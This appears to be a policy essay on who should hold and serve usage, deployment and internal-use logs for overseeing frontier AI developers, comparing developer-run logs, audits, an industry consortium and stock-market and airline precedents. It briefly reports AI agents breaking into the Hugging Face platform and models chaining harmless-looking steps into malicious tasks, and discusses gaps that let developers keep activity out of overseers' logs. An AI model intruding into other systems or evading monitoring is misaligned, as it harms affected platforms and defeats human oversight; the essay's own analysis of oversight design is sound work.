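# Who should operate the logging infrastructure that oversees frontier AI developers

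## What the records are and what running them involves

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone overseeing such a company, whether a regulator, a court or an outside researcher, needs to know which of its models are running, where, and what people use them for. Most of that information originates on the company's computers. Someone has to record it in a usable form, keep it safe and give it to the people entitled to see it.

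The operator is the organisation that collects, stores and serves the records. Each developer could operate its own system, or the developers could set up a consortium that they own and govern together. The third option is an independent body that the developers neither own nor control, which could be a public agency, or a non-profit or contractor answerable to one. Few writers on AI have addressed this choice directly. Much of the useful experience comes from the US stock market, where regulators have tried one kind of operator after another for nearly four decades.

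### Three kinds of record

A deployment record shows which model version a company put into service, when, where, for whom and with which safeguards. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use an invented case to work out what one should contain. A retail bank adapts a developer's model to answer mortgage questions. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank has to establish which version of the model was answering customers at the time, what standing instructions and settings it was using, how far the rollout had gone, who approved it, and whether anyone had since made an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many organisations these facts are scattered across engineers'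 tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

An overseer with good deployment records can check whether a company released a model before finishing its safety tests, or find every other customer still running a faulty version. The records don't show what anyone did with the model.

The overseer needs a usage log to see what users asked a model and what it did. Some usage logs hold the full text, and others hold only metadata, such as the time, the account and the volume of requests. Metadata might show that one account sends forty thousand requests every night, but the overseer needs the text to tell whether the account's owner is translating manuals or writing scam emails.

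*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls these records activity logs. It uses "agent" to mean an AI system that pursues long-range goals with little human supervision. Investigators can use the logs to trace a harm to a particular user's choices, and researchers can use them to look for harms too spread out for any single customer to notice. The paper gives the example of an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates and makes the hiring decision, where bias may become apparent only across the hiring of many companies. Catching such harms requires keeping the logs for a long time, because the effects can outlast the agent that caused them. A log can also include the agent's intermediate reasoning, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says developers can read.

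An internal-use log records how a developer's own staff or agents use its models inside the company. An overseer can use it to find out what the developer does with its models before or instead of selling them, such as how much of its research it delegates to them and what they can access on the company's systems. Chan and colleagues count purely internal use as deployment. They think visibility into it may be particularly important at organisations with crucial functions in society, and give banks and cloud companies as examples. Applying their point to frontier developers, which are not among their examples, is a small extension. Outsiders also have less evidence about internal use than about any other kind, because there is no customer who might complain or keep a copy.

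### One request and the records it leaves

A slightly more capable version of the bank's assistant described earlier could act as well as answer questions. For example, a customer could ask it to find a mortgage she can afford and book a meeting with a loan officer.

The customer has the conversation on her screen, may have saved a copy, and knows what she did next. She cannot see which model answered, which company trained it, or what instructions the bank added before her question.

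The bank can keep the fullest record of the exchange. It knows who she is, what instructions it sent with her question, which interest rates the assistant looked up in the product catalogue, what the assistant answered, and what the underwriters later decided. It also holds the deployment record for the assistant. It cannot see how the developer trained the underlying model or how the same model behaves at other banks, and it depends largely on the developer to tell it about upstream changes.

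The developer receives whatever text the bank's software sends and returns the model's output. Its usage log can hold both, along with the bank's account, the time and the exact model version. It can compare this traffic with that of all its other customers, which the bank cannot do. But the log identifies the bank rather than the person, unless the bank passes on her name, and the developer never learns whether the mortgage suited her. The developer may not keep the text, either. Chan and colleagues describe contracts that promise business customers no logging of inputs or outputs, sometimes with a brief exception; Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A developer under such a contract can still run automatic filters over the traffic as it passes, but an overseer who arrives a month later will have no text to read.

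The cloud provider rents out the chips on which the model runs, and it records who used how much computing, where and when, without needing to read the conversation. Its records can still reveal that somebody is running a model on a large scale. This matters most when the developer is not involved, as when someone runs a downloadable model on rented machines. Sometimes the cloud provider and the developer are the same company. The calendar service through which the agent booked the meeting logs a single incoming request and has no information about the mortgage.

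An investigator reconstructing the event has to join these records, which is much easier if they share a label. Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, which a company would attach to an agent's outputs much as web software attaches headers to its requests. These identifiers could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the business serving it. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support standards for such identifiers, partly so that people can tell which developer is accountable. Ojewale and colleagues also want shared identifiers and event formats, arguing that no single organisation controls a model's whole life. Without shared labels, an operator that gathers only the frontier developers' logs will see a very broad range of requests and answers but have poor information about who was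 responsible for them and what happened as a result.

### The separate jobs

"Operating the logs" sounds like one task. It breaks into at least seven, and different organisations can do them.

| Job | What it involves | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the format | Deciding which events count, which fields an entry has and how much text to keep | A regulator, a standards body, the developers jointly |
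| Generating entries | Writing the record when something happens | The party whose system handles the event |
| Storing | Keeping entries secure, possibly for years | The developer, a consortium, an agency, a contractor |
| Granting access | Deciding who may see which records and in what detail | The owner of the store, a regulator, an outside adjudicator |
| Checking accuracy | Testing entries against other evidence, such as a customer's copy or a cloud provider's bills | An auditor, a regulator, the operator |
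| Analysing | Searching the records for misuse, malfunctions and slow trends | Agency staff, researchers, the developer's safety team |
| Paying | Covering the cost of all the above | Developers, their customers, taxpayers |

Generating entries is the hardest of these tasks to transfer to another operator. The developer's systems handle the requests, so the developer writes the first record under any of the three arrangements, and an independent operator receives what the developer's software sends it. Engineers can make a log tamper-evident, so that later changes or deletions can be detected, but this protects an entry only after it has been written.

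Chan and colleagues suggest that access to the records can be limited both by how much detail a party sees and by how many records it sees. A party might get summary statistics, individual records without names, or records that identify people. It might see every record, only those returned by an approved search, or only particular records for which it has given a compelling reason. They also suggest that a third-party adjudicator could approve requests for identifiable information about specific users. This adjudicator would control the most sensitive decision in the system without storing any logs.

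These jobs can be split among different organizations, so there are many more than three options. A regulator could set the format, leave storage to the developers, and have the right to demand copies. A consortium could run the store while a public agency decides who can read the records, or an agency could own a database and hire a contractor to run it. The arrangement can also vary by type of record. Deployment records are short and comparatively few, so a developer could file them with an agency on a schedule while its usage logs stay where they are.

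### The stock market comparison

In the United States, investors trade shares and options on exchanges such as the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. They reach the exchanges through broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, oversees the exchanges and the broker-dealers. Self-regulatory organizations (SROs), which US law requires to police their own members, do much of the routine enforcement. The SROs are the exchanges and FINRA, which regulates brokers.

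The main record of all this activity is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that follows every order in listed stocks and options from its origin to its execution or cancellation. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how it works. Each firm or exchange that receives, passes on, changes, executes or cancels an order reports that step with an identifier attached. A contractor known as the plan processor, currently a FINRA subsidiary called FINRA CAT, uses the identifiers to link the reports and gives the whole sequence a single number. The mortgage example lacked this linking. CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

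Before the CAT, regulators tried two other kinds of operator. In the late 1980s they set up electronic blue sheets (EBS), under which brokers keep their own trade records and send them in a standard format on request. EBS is still running, but it covers only executed trades, so it cannot show orders that a manipulative trader places and then cancels. A 1996 settlement with the SEC required FINRA's predecessor to build a database called the Order Audit Trail System (OATS). A single SRO ran OATS, which at first covered only Nasdaq-listed shares. FINRA retired OATS in 2021, after the CAT had begun to replace it. The SROs jointly own the CAT under a 2012 rule that required them to create it together.

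On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed a fourth arrangement. It would rescind the 2012 rule and have SROs and broker-dealers report to "the Commission or its designee", with Congress paying for the system (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The word "designee" would allow one body to own the database and another to run it. The SEC would own the database and be responsible for its operation (Legis1, 2026, *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data*), but a securities industry trade group had already suggested that FINRA CAT could operate it. In August, SEC chairman Atkins had told his staff to draft a rule that used the current infrastructure and reporting specifications (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). Ownership and funding would therefore change, while the infrastructure, the reporting format and possibly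 the operator would stay the same.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) keeps trading records separate from customers' identities. Under an amendment of January 2026, it no longer has to collect customer and account information. It can still show one customer's trading across several brokers under a code, but a regulator who wants the customer's name has to ask the brokers.

For AI, the comparison is most useful on governance, cost and delay, where the content of an entry matters less, and weakest on privacy. An order is short and standardised, consisting of a security, a price, a quantity, a time and some codes. A conversation with an AI model can run for hours and cover a person's health, a legal dispute or an employer's secrets. It is also hard to classify, because a question about a toxin may come from a nurse or a poisoner and no field on a form can show which. An order with the customer's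 name removed is still useful to regulators and reveals little about the customer. Removing the name from a conversation may protect the user much less, because the text can identify them. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents act for people in many activities, information about the agents might amount to information about their users.

A single central database is less necessary for AI than it was for stocks. Thousands of broker-dealers trade in US markets, and one order can pass through several firms and exchanges. The SEC describes the older method of assembling a picture from separate sources as cumbersome, time-consuming and prone to error. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and a request to a model will often stay with one of them, so a regulator could plausibly ask each one for its records. This difference narrows as agents start using models from several companies.

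Internal use has only a loose parallel in financial markets. A broker-dealer trading for itself still needs a counterparty and usually an exchange, and each can produce its own record. A developer's agents working inside the company may leave no record with anyone else, except a cloud bill if the company rents its computing.

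## The case for leaving the records with the developers

In the simplest arrangement, each frontier developer keeps operating its own logs. A regulator sets minimum rules for what the developer records and how long it keeps the records, asks for particular records when it needs them, and relies on auditors to test whether the logs are sound. Nobody has to build a new database or agree on who governs it. Many parts of this arrangement already exist, but the rules that would matter most for usage logs are largely missing.

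### Speed, knowledge and secrecy

Suppose someone opens an account and uses a model to write malware. The developer's filters check requests as they arrive, so the company can suspend the account within minutes, pull up its earlier requests and look for other accounts that behave the same way. An outside operator with an identical copy of the log might spot the pattern, but would have to ask the developer to suspend the account. The copy would probably also arrive later. Broker-dealers report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) by 8 a.m. on the morning after a trading day, which is soon enough to investigate market manipulation but too late to interrupt it.

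This is a good argument for developers keeping a log, and hardly anyone disputes that they should. It is an argument against an outside operator only if the outside log would replace the developer's own or take engineers away from it.

The argument from knowledge is stronger, because a complete log can still be unreadable to someone who doesn't know the system. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe AI agents they deployed to check the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system logged the agents' calls to outside tools, but nobody could trace those calls to the applicants they concerned. In systems of this kind, one agent fetches documents, another reasons about them and a third combines the results. Guda and colleagues found that they had to record the messages between agents, because records of the separate model calls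 did not explain a decision. An outsider drafting a log format would have been unlikely to know this in advance. This is one deployment at a business that uses AI models, and a frontier developer's internal systems may be easier or harder to read. Still, the people who built those systems are the most likely to know what a log entry means and when a software update has changed its meaning.

Leaving the logs with the developers also avoids creating a second copy for thieves to attack, and avoids passing users' conversations to an organisation they never dealt with. A usage log can contain customers' secrets and the developer's own standing instructions to its model. An internal-use log could show, almost day by day, which research ideas a company is pursuing. Developers therefore have the most to lose if internal-use logs are copied, though these are also the records for which overseers have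 the least outside evidence.

A company may not act on the information it has. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity, months before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The case for developer-run logs therefore holds only if someone outside the chain of command can read them.

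### What developers keep now

The table compares policies that three developers had published by the end of 2025.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Conversations the company treats differently |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude, personal accounts | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them, or up to five years if the user allows training on them | Up to two years for text that its filters flag as breaking the rules, and up to seven for the filters' scores |
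| OpenAI's API, through which businesses build on its models | Up to 30 days in the logs it uses to detect abuse; approved customers can have nothing kept | Longer where the law requires it |
| Google's Gemini app, personal accounts | 18 months unless the user changes the setting; 72 hours if the user turns saving off | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |

The companies chose these retention periods to run their products, train models and catch abuse, but an overseer has different needs. Someone who starts investigating a harm six months later may find the text only if the user agreed to training, a filter flagged the conversation or a reviewer happened to read it. Filters are least likely to flag the slow, spread-out harms that justify long retention, such as bias across many companies' hiring. A lot of hiring and lending would take place in business traffic, where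 the text can be deleted within a month.

A court can quickly change which records a developer keeps. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices. The company had to keep saving new logs until late September. The order changed record-keeping for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and it required no new agency or database. But it could not recover earlier conversations that OpenAI had already deleted under its normal policy.

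### What the law requires them to keep

Lawmakers in the European Union have already adopted this arrangement for some AI systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as Guda and colleagues quote it, says that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period. Nobody sends the logs to a central store. Authorities can demand them from a provider if they give reasons, much as US regulators request trading records from brokers through EBS.

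The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The reported date is now December 2, 2027.

The act's logging requirements apply to high-risk systems, which it defines mainly by use, including hiring, credit scoring and policing. If the bank in the earlier mortgage example used a model to score applicants' creditworthiness, the scoring system would be high-risk, and the bank would have to keep the system's logs. Supplying the underlying model would not by itself make the frontier developer the system's provider. A general chatbot also does not become high-risk just by being very capable. The six-month minimum therefore applies mostly to the frontier developers' customers.

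US credit law has a similar effect. The regulation requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered". Guda and colleagues conclude that a lender using agents needs records good enough to reconstruct each decision. They report that none of the agent software they used produced such records without extra engineering.

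Other rules apply to frontier developers specifically, but they cover different things. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way to show compliance with a separate part of the AI Act. Companies that sign it keep documentation of each model for ten years after release and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Those with the most capable models also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in July 2025.

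California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model they release. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also send the office summaries, by default every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the full version for five years. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the act will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's similar RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1,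 2027, has a shorter incident deadline of 72 hours and an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

SB 53's summaries of internal risk come closest to an internal-use log, but they contain the company's conclusions without the log entries behind them. A developer could in principle comply with the code and both state laws while deleting every ordinary conversation after a month. Lawmakers could narrow this gap without building new infrastructure by extending a six-month minimum retention period to frontier developers' usage and internal-use logs. They would then have to decide what to do about contracts that promise business customers no retention.

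### Outside audit

People who distrust self-policing don't necessarily want to move the records. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a profession of private auditors, some for-profit and some not, who would check developers' safety and security claims against confidential information. They think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that assess themselves, but they also don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and agility. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers, and Brundage and colleagues see no reason why AI should be different. An auditor might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or get an AI-written summary of material that nobody outside may see.

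How much an audit proves depends on what the auditor can examine, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express this. AAL-1 represents the best current practice, and they recommend it as the starting point for all frontier developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the whole organisation. At each higher level, auditors would take less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any material deception by the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

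Auditors get more access at higher levels and in audits with a wider scope. This access can include the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff.

Brundage and colleagues devised the levels for safety and security claims in general. For logs, AAL-1 might mean that an auditor reads extracts chosen by the developer and checks that they match its description of the system. At AAL-2, the auditor might query the logs directly and compare them with the computing records, which would expose some gaps. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out that the developer had kept a whole stream of internal use out of the log. An overseer who leaves the records with developers today can check reasonably well what the logs contain, but much less well what they omit.

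Timing is a separate difficulty. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors have become central to plans for controlling frontier AI, but that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their assumptions stop holding, and that periodic deep reviews be combined with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of a model's API. Continuous monitoring makes even more sense for logs. If a developer deletes text after 30 days, an auditor who visits once a year can read about a twelfth of that year's conversations.

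### Internal audit

A team inside the company can look at the records more often than an outside team can. Internal auditors are employees or contractors who examine how an organisation manages its risks. They report directly to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers whose work they examine. Banks and listed companies have had them for decades. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how a frontier developer might set up such a team. It starts from the EU code of practice, which requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing whether their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

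An audit can examine the model, the developer's governance, or the systems around the model. Audits of the model test for dangerous capabilities and give the most direct evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date fast. Audits of governance look at who can approve a release or override a safety decision. Audits of the surrounding systems cover logging, and check whether the logs capture the relevant interactions in live operation and whether the monitoring leads to any action. Gomez and colleagues expect those findings to last longer than findings about a model, since logging and access controls change more slowly. Ordinary IT auditors also have much of the necessary skill. This helps the case for developer-run logs, because checking them doesn't depend on the very small number of people who can evaluate a frontier model.

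Employees can audit sensitive material with less risk of leaks than outside specialists, but their independence is easier to question. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief audit executive inside the company directs outside specialists and decides how much each of them may see. Access can range from organisation charts and written policies, through incident records and staff interviews, to logs and code. The company can limit the risk of leaks by restricting specialists to a sealed environment, setting a time limit, or capping how much they retrieve.

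Audits are usually annual. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so about three would be released between audits. Quarterly or continuous checks would keep up better but would interrupt the safety teams more often.

There is some evidence that internal audit catches faulty logs. In the credit deployment that Guda and colleagues describe, they found the two most consequential failures through internal audit or by watching the live system, not through adversarial testing. One was the untraceable tool calls. The other was that the system still retrieved an outdated policy, so it demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Management had good reason to want both problems found. An internal auditor at a frontier developer may have to report something that management would prefer to keep quiet, such as a gap in the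 internal-use log shortly before a major release, and the credit case can't show what would happen then.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a two-page agreement with President Trump that adopts much of this structure. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, although "super intelligence" here simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers:

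- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above.

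According to that account, none of the layers requires developers to keep usage logs or deployment records, hold them for a set time or show them to the government. The commitments do depend on records of some kind. An internal team can hardly confirm that detection works without a log of what the system detected, and an auditor would want to see the same log. Each company can decide what that log contains and when to delete it.

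The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump defended self-policing partly by saying that the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into, which is a rough version of the argument from knowledge.

In December, the six companies agreed with the administration's AI task force that by December 31, 2026, each would form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have a board committee review compliance by the same date. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The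 companies will therefore hire auditors before they have minimum standards, unless they finish the standards early. A regulator who wanted better logs from this process could press for the January standards to include a retention period and a list of required log entries.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Each developer will choose its own auditor, agree the scope and pay for the work. An auditor who finds too much may not get the next contract. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or leave its largest risks out of the scope. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from rules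 favouring accredited auditors, but the accord does leave these points undefined. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, also questions whether the way Anthropic, one of the signatories, lets outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight.

Defenders of the arrangement can reply that listed companies also choose and pay the auditors of their accounts, and investors still rely on the results. In the United States, however, investors have more to rely on than an auditor's reputation, because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can punish them. Congress created this non-profit body after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would have its standards approved by the government and could withdraw a firm's accreditation. They would also have auditors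 disclose their financial ties to developers, standardise contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient firm, and impose a waiting period on people moving between auditors and developers. They consider it urgent to explore other ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

Logs are somewhat easier to audit honestly than safety judgements. An auditor could open ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer, send requests on known dates and later check that each one appears in the log with the right model version. A missing entry would be difficult to explain away, and a second auditor could easily repeat the test. Outside auditors can't test the logs of a developer's internal use this way, because they have no internal accounts.

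These safeguards would address much of the objection, but the accord includes none of them, and the companies are due to hire their auditors by the end of December. Even if developers kept every log on their own computers, the most important safeguard would require a body independent of them to decide who is fit to inspect the logs.

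## The case for an industry consortium

An auditor who inspects one developer's logs can learn a lot about that developer but very little about what its users do elsewhere. A consortium's operator would receive records from all the frontier developers in one format, so it could follow a user or an agent from one company to the next.

### What five separate logs miss

Suppose someone planning to extort money from a hospital spreads the work over five developers' models in one week. He asks the first which company supplies the hospital's scheduling software. The second explains a known flaw in that software, and the third writes a script to check computers for the flaw, which he says is for a security review. The fourth drafts a polite email from the supplier to the hospital's IT staff. The fifth helps with a program that encrypts many files quickly. Office staff and security engineers make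 requests like these every day, so each developer's filters could reasonably let his through.

An analyst who saw all five entries together would have good reason to look further, but the operator needs something the entries share in order to link them. Each developer could use the same secret key to turn the user's phone number into a code, which would be identical at every company and hard to reverse without the key. The operator could then match the codes using metadata alone. But a careful criminal would use a different phone number at each company. The operator would then have to search the text for common elements, such as the name of the software, which would require it to hold far more private material.

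Some of the benefit doesn't require a pooled log. If one company bans a user who then signs up with another, the two could catch this by exchanging lists of banned accounts. Exchanging lists wouldn't have helped in the hospital example, because no company had banned the user or even flagged him.

AI agents strengthen the case for a consortium. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), OpenAI warned in July 2026 that its models were getting good at chaining harmless-looking actions into something malicious. OpenAI, which was describing its own systems, concluded that developers should monitor an agent's whole task rather than each step. But if an agent sends parts of its task to models from several companies, none of those companies can monitor the whole task alone.

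A common format would also make statistics comparable. If one developer counts every blocked request as an incident and another counts only what gets past its filters, a regulator can't tell which has the bigger problem. The developers' engineers could revise the format when their systems change.

Governments struggle to hire people with the skills to analyse these logs. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, and argues that Congress doesn't in practice let civil servants earn that much. An industry-funded body could pay it, and its members would share the cost of analysts whom each would otherwise have to hire. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) points out that such a body could also employ people with security clearances. Both works discuss bodies that set and enforce safety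 standards, but the hiring argument applies equally to log analysts.

### What the Frontier Model Forum exchanges

Several developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that launched in July 2023 with industry support. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). xAI, which signed the White House accord, is not among them.

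In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information with one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and ways of corrupting training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get into models or tamper with them, including who might be responsible and how they operate.
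- Capabilities of concern, such as evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. It planned to try exchanging information with frontier developers that were not members.

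None of the three categories covers routine usage logs, deployment records or internal-use logs. Members share the findings they choose to, but not the logs behind them. The hospital extortionist would not appear in these exchanges, because no member would have had a finding to report.

The companies have come somewhat closer to sharing records about users. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said in April 2026 that they were using the Forum to exchange detection methods and information about breaches of their terms of service. They wanted to stop Chinese companies from using their models' outputs as training data. So direct rivals will pool information about misuse when they have a strong reason to. But this misuse costs the developers money, and they may be less eager to share records of harms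 to other people.

The Forum also does a different job from a log operator that answers to a regulator. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response Frontier AI Risks* separates the Forum's exchanges from incident reporting, in which a company reports to an authority within a set period after something goes wrong. Members may also brief governments, but Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) describes these briefings as voluntary and "shaped by mutual agreement", so an overseer can't use them to demand a particular record.

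### Proposals modelled on FINRA

FINRA, which is funded by the industry and supervised by the SEC, writes and enforces rules for US brokers. In 2026 the idea of a similar body for AI attracted unusually wide support. Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, in June. In July Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, made a personal proposal for a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed his proposal and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI called it thoughtful.

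Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government version that would have reported to the SEC. Its funding and tests were still unclear in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go ahead without government oversight, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. They hoped to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, gives more detail on the authority's planned functions, which include rules for reporting incidents and a way to certify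 auditors.

| Proposal | Who would govern it | What information it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO | Independent directors and industry representatives, under a federal agency | Companies' statements that they followed their safety frameworks, and confidential audit reports |
| Hassabis's standards body | A board including independent experts and open-source representatives, with federal oversight | Models to test, up to 30 days before release |
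| Thomas's self-regulatory organization | A board with an independent majority, under a new federal supervisor | Whatever its examiners find when they audit training, internal models and monitoring after release |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The three companies; membership rules still open | Unclear; it would write the rules for incident reports |

These plans borrow FINRA's funding and rule-making, but none includes a shared store of usage logs, even though FINRA ran one such database, OATS, for trading orders and its subsidiary runs another, the CAT. Thomas comes closest, since examiners could hardly audit a company's monitoring without reading some logs. Google would limit auditors to predefined sets of documents, such as the public descriptions of its models, partly to protect trade secrets, and auditors could not check logs from those documents alone.

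The proposed bodies also differ in how much the industry would control them. The Standards Authority's founders plan it as an industry consortium. Thomas's organization would be closer to an independent body, because outsiders would hold most of the board seats and a federal agency would have to approve its rules.

Other proposals rely on government-licensed private verifiers. In 2019, Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield suggested that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Fathom, a US non-profit, promotes a similar scheme, and a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given developers some protection in lawsuits if a licensed body certified them. These plans centre on certification and do not include a common log. A verifier would need to see a company's records, but if five developers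 hired four different verifiers, nobody would have the combined view that is the main attraction of a consortium.

### How airlines pool their flight data

US airlines have shared sensitive safety records since 2007 through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme. They contribute data that aircraft record on routine flights, such as speed and rate of descent, and reports in which pilots and other staff describe their own mistakes. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the pooled data. A board with members from the industry and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), decides which studies MITRE may carry out.

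MITRE keeps the names of airlines and crew out of the results. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landings, for example, with the average for all airlines, but it can't look up a competitor's. FAA rules also prevent the agency from using data from an approved flight-data programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Without that protection, a pilot who reported a mistake might be providing evidence for a disciplinary case, and pilots would probably stop filing reports.

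The airlines contribute because pooled data can reveal hazards that a single airline might miss. An airline that receives three ground-proximity warnings at the same airport in a year may put them down to chance, but if twenty airlines have each had three on the same approach, the route probably needs changing. Each airline also has a commercial interest in its rivals' safety, since a crash frightens passengers away from all of them.

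*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar incentives for AI. Under its reciprocity rule, only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. The paper also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as they report in good faith. The framework covers risk assessments, incidents and safeguards, so using it to run a pooled usage log would extend its scope.

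ASIAS is good evidence that competitors will give sensitive operating data to a holder they trust. But it is designed to find hazards and is much less useful for checking a particular company. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's own inspectors still had limited access to it. The FAA can accept this because it also certifies aircraft and inspects airlines directly. An AI overseer with only an equivalent of ASIAS could learn that jailbreaks were becoming more common, but not whether a particular developer had given an unreleased model access to its servers.

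Removing names would also protect AI developers less well than it protects airlines, because there are only a handful of developers and dozens of airlines. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers might work out a developer's identity from the tests it ran. They propose giving government the named versions, which would make the pool more useful for enforcement but give developers more reason to withhold information.

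### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and exchanging prices or sales plans can expose them to liability. Even the metadata in a pooled usage log could reveal to a developer which big customers were moving to a rival and how much demand a new model had attracted, and logs of internal use would be more sensitive still.

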